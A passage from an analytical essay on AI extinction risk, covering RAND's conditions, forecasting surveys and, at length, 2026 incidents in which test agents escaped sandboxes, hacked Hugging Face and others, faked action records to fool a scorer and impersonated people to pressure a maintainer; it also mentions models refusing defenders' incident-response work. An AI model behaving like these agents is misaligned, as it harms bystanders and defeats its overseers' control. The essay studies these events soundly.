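Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The fourth is easy to overlook. People run the power stations and data centres that AI depends on, and according to the report, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down in a sufficiently deadly pandemic. An AI that killed its maintainers too early would stop running before it had killed all the survivors.

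A terrorist with a chatbot might meet the first condition but would struggle with the rest. He would have to survive the plague he released, then spend years hunting down survivors in isolated villages without fuel or communications. The remaining paths to extinction require a persistent agent as well as a weapon, and people who see AI as an existential threat have long warned about a persistent agent that wants people dead. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four properties, perhaps unintentionally.

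Most CBRN catastrophes, then, would fall far short of extinction. An attack that killed 800 million people would be 8,000 times as deadly as the smallest epidemic in the biosecurity forecasts, which kills 100,000, yet nine in ten people would survive. The smaller death toll is reason enough to want DNA suppliers to screen their orders, so supporters of screening don't need to mention extinction. People who are mainly worried about extinction should care more about whether AI systems can acquire resources, hide what they do and run without human help.

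RAND's first condition is less secure than the other three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that catastrophe needs no hostility or explicit intention to harm people, and lists organisational failure and competition between developers among the possible causes. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since that article also counts irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but it is also substantive. RAND says nobody could unintentionally overheat the planet on this scale, because doing so would require hiding the work from human observers. That holds only while the observers can stop the work. If machines already ran most of industry, an AI indifferent to people could openly make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else.

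Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research. He thinks all of these are worthwhile even if AI never threatens extinction. He rejects shutting down AI development because, he argues, people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

### Taking control first

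The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main point is that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly 0.01%, and the country then surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

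This is a strong objection to using the four conditions as a test of existential risk. Most of the obstacles RAND identified are things people do, such as hiding in remote places, noticing strange chemical plants, and stopping maintenance of the data centres. Each obstacle gets smaller if people already take orders from the AI.

Rotterdam is a weaker example than the Observatory suggests. Germany already had an army in the country, so the bombing demonstrated force that everybody knew Germany had. The Netherlands was also free again five years later because other countries kept fighting, whereas an existential catastrophe requires a takeover that nobody ever reverses.

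The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. The objection is fair, but a threat with no named method is very hard to assess. When a commenter asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, the answer was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill the other, as in many genocides. This explains how extinction could follow a takeover, but not how the takeover would happen. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it.

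The same debate resumed in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that a self-improving AI might make new organisms in an automated laboratory. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks it could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that biology depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that if design were enough, "drug design would be very easy". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that claims nobody can disprove aren't scientific.

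Xing's argument is persuasive about any AI that resembles today's. But Soares is talking about a system much more capable than any scientist, and Xing's experience of how hard biology is for people is weaker evidence about such a system. Khlaaf's complaint applies to the broad claim that a superintelligence would find some way to kill us, but several parts of the argument can be tested. For example, researchers can measure whether models deceive their operators or resist shutdown, and this year's break-ins by AI agents are evidence about how well companies control them.

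Two months after the extinction report, RAND also published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which recommended emergency plans for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its definition of loss of control covers "potentially catastrophic consequences" whether or not a human or machine intends them.

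### Decisive and accumulative risk

RAND and its critics mostly picture humanity losing in a single moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk, which she defines as a sudden, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She cites Ord, who wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

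Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually treated as AI ethics problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, fabricated videos might make people distrust elections, and automated fraud might make them distrust banks. A cyberattack on the power grid might then cause a collapse that a healthier society would have avoided. None of these events is an existential threat on its own, and the collapse doesn't require an AI system with its own goals.

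The idea resembles Chin's gradual loss of control, although in Chin's version people lose control mainly by losing jobs and autonomy. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* makes a related criticism of the 2023 extinction statement, arguing that comparing AI to a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It calls nuclear winter a better comparison.

Accumulative risk is much harder to study with RAND's method. An analyst can check whether 12,000 warheads are enough to irradiate the world's farmland, but nobody knows how to measure how close a society is to collapse. The idea of accumulative risk could also lead people to treat every harm from AI as existential. Still, RAND itself makes a sensible accumulative argument when it says that a weakened remnant of humanity might not survive the next disaster.

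If the risk is decisive, it makes sense for governments to concentrate on the few companies that could build a superintelligence. If it is accumulative, laws on fraud, cybersecurity and political advertising also help prevent existential catastrophe, and a government that watched only the most powerful models would miss much of the problem.

### How likely people think it is

RAND's team were sceptical of putting a probability on extinction. Many others have tried, and insiders call the result "p(doom)".

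The best-known early attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and specialists in various risks. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers had people debate in teams and offered prizes for accuracy, hoping the two groups would converge. They did not converge on most risks. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Both groups evidently agreed with RAND that most catastrophes would leave survivors.

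The institute then picked 22 thoughtful people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. Its paper, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public, provides newer figures. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 round on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Will we all die from artificial intelligence?* (2026), a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Both groups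 roughly doubled their estimates when the institute asked them to assume rapid AI progress.

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were much closer together than in 2022, mainly because the experts gave lower numbers. The panel has different members and the questions differ slightly, so the lower numbers don't show that experts changed their minds.

The other much-quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was asked a slightly modified version of the question.

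| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026 panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | The same | 2.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
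| Attendees of a 2026 conference on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Between 40% and 60% |

The last three rows illustrate selection effects. People who attend an evening event about AI extinction are more worried than people who publish papers on machine learning. Wording also affects the answers. When the 2023 survey asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047. When it asked when all labour could be fully automated, the median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as a framing effect. If researchers' answers about timing are that sensitive to wording, their answers about extinction probably are too.

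A broad definition of catastrophe can also make an estimate sound alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practice continues. But losses of $100 billion were enough to qualify as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

Individual estimates vary even more. The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he thinks the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade is above 10%, although he considers the risk from current models low. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all*, cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026)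 reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, says the danger is far less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10% to 20%, but adds that anybody who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 models. The median was 10.0%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same text, so their answers are far from independent, and the narrow range is little evidence that the estimate is right.

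### Are the numbers worth using?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all these figures. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because there have been millions of crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact because the physics is well understood. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI and no accepted theory of it, so they think any estimate is only a personal judgement expressed as a number.

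A forecaster's record is little help in judging forecasts of catastrophe, because it comes from questions about more ordinary events. Waiting won't tell us much about who was right either. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.1%. If the catastrophe happens, there may be no one left to compare the forecasts. If 2030 arrives without one, the first person had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.11 to 1.

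Other academics object to how researchers collect the numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 people invited to the 2023 survey. He declined because he thought many questions took the perspective of people who already expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others like him also declined, the results overstate researchers' concern. Ananya Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found little sign that existential risk was a leading worry. Building neural networks also may not make someone an authority on how a species might go extinct, a subject RAND's physical scientist may know more about.

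*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies that probabilities make people accountable, since anyone can check who has been consistently right about AI progress. Such checks work well for questions that resolve soon, but less well for extinction by 2100 unless skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones, and nobody has shown that it does.

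A better reply is that nobody can dismiss the risk as too small to bother with if nobody knows whether it is 0.1% or 10%. A minister who refuses to consider any estimate still has to decide how much to spend, and that decision will imply one. The critics are right that a figure such as 5% is weak evidence on its own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a median conceals both. Comparisons within one survey seem more useful. Both groups on the panel thought that faster AI progress would about double the danger, which could be informative even if every absolute number is wrong.

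### What present lives alone can justify

Much of the dispute about probability matters less if the policy is cheap. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a version of this point in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think this makes it mostly unnecessary to appeal to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should dominate many of our choices. Longtermists often argue that extinction is uniquely terrible because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far, because it implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk, which democratic voters would never accept.

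A rough calculation with the panel's forecasts shows why. American agencies judge safety rules by the value of a statistical life, which is the total people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together add up to one life saved. A round figure of $10 million is slightly lower than what agencies now use. A catastrophe that killed 10% of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would kill about 34 million.

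| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Expected American deaths | 102,000 | 34,000 |
| Value of removing the whole risk | $1.02 trillion | $340 billion |
| Value of removing a tenth of it | $102 billion | $34 billion |

Even on the superforecasters' estimate, the government should be willing to pay up to $34 billion for measures that remove a tenth of the risk by 2030. This figure leaves out foreigners, future generations, economic damage and any catastrophe that kills fewer than 10% of people. Many of the measures, such as pandemic surveillance, would also reduce other dangers. The case for policies like this depends little on whether Hubinger or LeCun is right about extinction.

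The argument has three limits. The first is that the calculation estimates the value of reducing the risk but doesn't show whether any particular measure would reduce it, so a government could spend $34 billion on safety research without lowering the risk.

Cost-benefit analysis also gives almost no special weight to extinction. RAND's hypothetical pathogen, which kills 99.99% of people, would leave 34,000 Americans alive. If it killed them too, the number of deaths would rise by only a hundredth of one percent, and so would the estimated cost. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore justify spending very little on refuges designed to keep a few thousand people alive. A longtermist would give those last deaths far more weight, because without survivors there would be no future generations. One doesn't have to be a longtermist to find the cost-benefit approach unsatisfactory. In *The Precipice*,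 Ord also bases the case for preventing extinction on what we owe to the past, and many people would think it especially bad to be the generation that ended humanity.

The third limit concerns expensive measures, such as halting frontier AI development. On the median expert's forecast, removing the entire risk until 2030 is worth about $1 trillion to Americans, so a halt would fail the test if it cost them more than that in lost growth and medical progress. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that everyone dies within a decade implies 34 million expected American deaths, valued at $340 trillion. That is more than ten times the annual output of the American economy and far more than people could pay. On that estimate, a halt would easily pass if it removed even a small part of the risk. The decision therefore depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which Narayanan and Kapoor say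 nobody can supply.

Some people would rather ask how much risk is tolerable than put a price on it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. But the respondents included former under secretaries and retired flag officers, who are not an obviously alarmist group and are used to accepting some risk of catastrophe in exchange for security.

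## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. RAND's scenarios and the forecasters' percentages, by contrast, concern events that haven't happened.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

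The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test without many of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some may be impossible.

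Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other notes in a shared service meant for installing software. Three outside investigators, two from METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), then spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

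METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had got the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Early accounts said the agents were stealing answers, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets.

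The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The attack was already fading because many of the agents' runs had ended the day before, including those of every main coordinator METR identified. METR doesn't know why they ended. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents based on a different internal model used keys and code left behind by earlier agents to gain administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert that day led OpenAI to discover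 the problem. It stopped the tests, connected the problem to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for that attack, an internal research model it had never planned to release.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner. The models therefore mistook real companies for part of the exercise at first.

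The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal test model, stopped when it worked out that the company it had broken into was not part of the exercise.

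The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

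| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Extent | About 700 agents in one attack | Six of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Who first noticed the break-in or attempt | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |

The rates, which are about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic and one in 12 for AISI, are not directly comparable. Anthropic searched a huge and varied set of tests, most of which presumably gave the models no open path to the internet, while AISI ran one hard challenge with the internet available throughout. Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where AISI knows of no clear case like these.

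### How well each framing fits

The attack doesn't fit the CBRN framing because it involved neither a malicious person nor a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Even a perfect uplift trial of OpenAI's research model in early July would have shown nothing about the coming attack, because such trials measure how much a model helps a person, and no person was using the model to attack anyone.

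The misuse threat model may have contributed to the incidents. ExploitGym is largely a misuse test, since OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before customers get it. AISI likewise gave its agents the conditions that a capable human attacker would have. Switching off the filters inside the company can seem safe to people who think the danger comes from malicious customers, since there are none there. Anthropic now acknowledges that a test with fictional targets can look low-risk when it isn't.

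The nearest CBRN parallel is an accident in a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens to defend against them. Biosafety rules exist for such accidents, and much of what OpenAI has since promised, such as several independent layers of isolation, would be familiar to a biosafety officer. The parallel is limited because AI agents, unlike viruses, can search for gaps in their containment and share what they find with other agents.

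The Hugging Face intrusion was nowhere close to an existential event. Hugging Face could replace the stolen passwords, and OpenAI could rebuild its cluster. RAND listed four things an AI would need to kill everyone, and these agents clearly lacked three of them. They did not aim to harm people, did not control weapons or factories, and depended completely on computers that OpenAI was paying for. Activity on Hugging Face dropped sharply when the coordinators' runs ended.

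The remaining condition is the ability to deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. OpenAI's agents put a great deal of effort into deceiving the automated scorer. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained faked records of what the agent had done, although all the fakes METR saw were small tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". AISI's case is more worrying on this point because an agent set out to deceive real people without being instructed to, and failed because one maintainer was careful.

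Loss of control means that AI agents act against their developer's intentions and that nobody can readily stop or correct them. The agents did act against OpenAI's intentions, but the evidence on the second condition is mixed. OpenAI shut the tests down without much trouble once it understood what was going on. However, an earlier attempt to correct the problem had failed, even if OpenAI didn't yet know what it was correcting. After the agents' activity crashed the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI revoked their credentials, closed the route they had used and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. The incident doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's stricter definition, since OpenAI regained control without extreme cost.

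The incident shows that several steps of the loss-of-control chain can happen in practice. A capable system pursued something its developers didn't intend, found an opportunity, and kept going for days while people missed the signs. The last step, irreversible harm, is still a matter of argument.

### Misalignment, bad incentives or ordinary software risk

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the three investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, goes further, saying it "might be the last one we get". People who see early misalignment here have considerable evidence. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and these records show agents noting that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joining it. The records undercut Fortune's July heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent held back, reasoning that it should not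 harm real infrastructure, until another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

Some agents refused. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. But METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

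A second reading is that the incidents resulted from how OpenAI trained and contained the models. Some agents had cheated during training by breaking into the systems around their tasks, and the rewards they received for it made them more likely to do it again. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The company then gave the model a very large budget to work on tasks that may have had no solution. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board.

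Containment was also poor. An internal team at OpenAI had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both stress these missed signals. Anthropic similarly describes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for models that had been told they were in a simulation, but it is less fair for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and kept attacking.

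These two readings conflict less than they appear to. If training rewards cheating and the model learns to cheat, bad incentives have caused misalignment, because what the model pursues no longer matches what its developers intend. The remaining disagreement is whether better incentives and sandboxes will eliminate the misalignment.

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the same instructions and software as the versions customers use. But in testing on this scale, even a reduction that large can leave some attackers. It would have left about seven of the 700, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

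The third reading is that the incidents are an ordinary software risk. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental alarmism and claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The agents used tactics they had learned in training, many of which human hackers have used for decades, in a badly secured sandbox with the usual protections turned off. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to extremes to see how it fails. It also calls the concept of misalignment "incoherent", because people apply it both when a model obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack a website.

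That complaint is right about loose usage, but calling the bioweapon case "misuse" and reserving "misalignment" for the other case resolves it. Misalignment in this sense doesn't require all of humanity to agree on what it wants, although the essay suggests it does. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers were misaligned because OpenAI didn't want them there.

The point about volition also matters little here, because the instrumental convergence thesis never depended on malice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is probably true. But OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials because these might be useful to the group, which is close to what the thesis predicts. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct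 "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want.

The essay's best argument is that every high-profile case involved models being tested with safeguards off. This is a good reason not to expect a customer's chatbot to attack anyone soon. It is less reassuring about AI companies, because they have to train and test every model before its final safeguards exist, and these tests harmed bystanders.

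### What would separate the readings

METR's investigation left out most of the questions that would help. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and that its own wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls. It also says that the three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the attack.

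Researchers could learn more about the cause by running the same models in a properly sealed copy of the test and changing one thing at a time, such as whether the task is solvable, whether the instructions forbid outside targets, or whether the agent can see messages from others. If the agents broke into outside systems because their tasks were impossible, they should stop when the tasks are solvable. AISI's records already suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because in some runs its agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

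They could also retrain a model without the rewards for cheating. If it then stayed within its limits on new kinds of task, the second reading would become much more plausible. A model that behaves only when it has reason to think someone is watching would be strong evidence for the first. The third would gain support if incidents became rare once companies applied normal security practice, and stayed rare as models improved. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop, which is hopeful, but this was a single run and the model had already broken in.

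OpenAI's research model would be the most informative subject for these experiments, but METR couldn't question it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but it makes it harder to find out why the model was dangerous. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate, ideally with independent researchers, what "motives" drove the most serious ones and how training produced those motives.

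### Why cyber capability belongs to both framings

Cyber capability is a reason for concern in both framings, even though it isn't part of CBRN. The same hacking ability that lets a model help a criminal break into a hospital's network also lets an agent break out of the computer its developers have confined it to. Skill at virology, by contrast, can help a terrorist but doesn't help an agent escape a sandbox.

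OpenAI expects attackers to copy what its agents did in the July accident. In its technical report, it predicts that attackers will refine groups of cooperating agents and use them deliberately, and it calls such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies. It also expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

The two dangers still need different protections. Refusals and customer checks do nothing to stop an agent that the company itself is running with the filters off. Stopping it requires isolation, monitoring and a quick way to shut it down. Stronger defences at outside companies, such as fixing software flaws quickly and reviewing new code carefully, help whether the intruder is a criminal or a runaway test. This makes resilience unusually attractive for cyber risk.

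Misuse safeguards can also hinder defenders. Fortune reports that Anthropic's models refused much of the work of responding to the Hugging Face attack, so the defenders turned to an open-source model. A request to analyse an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. Banning open-weight models to keep hacking skills from spreading would therefore also harm defenders, although giving them trusted access might reduce the harm.

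### Pauses and safety cases

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found signs of trouble. AISI is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. OpenAI went further, partly because its next model, Astra, was even more capable. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI also announced it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was rewriting its safety rules.

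OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in training and tests where its stronger models can use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved the monitor with hindsight, so this probably overstates how well the monitor would work in the next incident. The method also depends on models continuing to reason openly. In July the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to hide their reasoning. Later models might hide theirs.

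On 26 August the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI said that before proceeding it would study smaller training runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This plan comes close to a safety case for continuing to train. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about whether a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given context".

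A rule that requires a safety case only before a developer deploys a model would not have applied to the model that led the July attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A rule that requires one before frontier training or testing continues would have applied. When the tests resumed on 7 July, OpenAI would have had to argue in writing that its sandbox worked, two days after learning that agents had taken administrator control of a service inside it. OpenAI might still have reached the wrong conclusion, but somebody would have had to explain the message board, which the leaders handling the response didn't know existed.

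A safety case that a company writes and approves for itself works only if the company is willing to stop an expensive training run, so outside review matters. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Capability is a sensible trigger, but the requirements would have to take effect while a model is still on the company's own computers, because the models that attacked outside systems this summer were all running there, except those in a government laboratory or at a testing partner.

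## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Company safety policies began with a worry about what customers might do with the models available to them, rather than about runaway test agents. The best known is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules first published in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. But when Anthropic first moved a model to a higher safety level, its concern was weapons.

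### Levels borrowed from the laboratory

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use for handling microbes. At the first biosafety level, people can work on an open bench with microbes that rarely make a healthy adult ill. At the fourth, they use sealed suits or sealed cabinets to handle viruses such as Ebola. In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but whose help was unreliable or no better than a search engine's. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had a low level of autonomy. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels.

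AI Safety Levels differ from biosafety levels in two ways. A biologist can look up the level for Ebola before handling it, because others have studied the virus for decades, but an AI company finds out what a model can do only after training has begun and has to repeat the assessment for the next model. Biosafety levels also protect mainly against accidents, whereas the ASL-3 safeguards protect mainly against thieves and malicious customers.

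The levels work through what Anthropic (2026) calls conditional or if-then commitments. If a model reaches a capability threshold, stated safeguards must be in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree to a rule like this because it imposes no burden until a model reaches the threshold, but somebody has to recognise when that happens.

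In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring itself to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. When this was uncertain, the policy favoured stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

### How Claude Opus 4 triggered ASL-3

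Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined that the model needed them. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, according to the report. But Opus 4 did better on the tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would give meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said its modelling suggested that a novice might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

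The null result of Hong and colleagues' trial that summer doesn't make Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 a mistake, since the company had to decide before the trial ran. Activating it needlessly would deny some honest biologists useful answers, but wrongly holding back could lead to an epidemic.

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and protected them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added several layers to this. Anthropic (2026), on the page that records the policy's history, gives the plans it published in October 2024:

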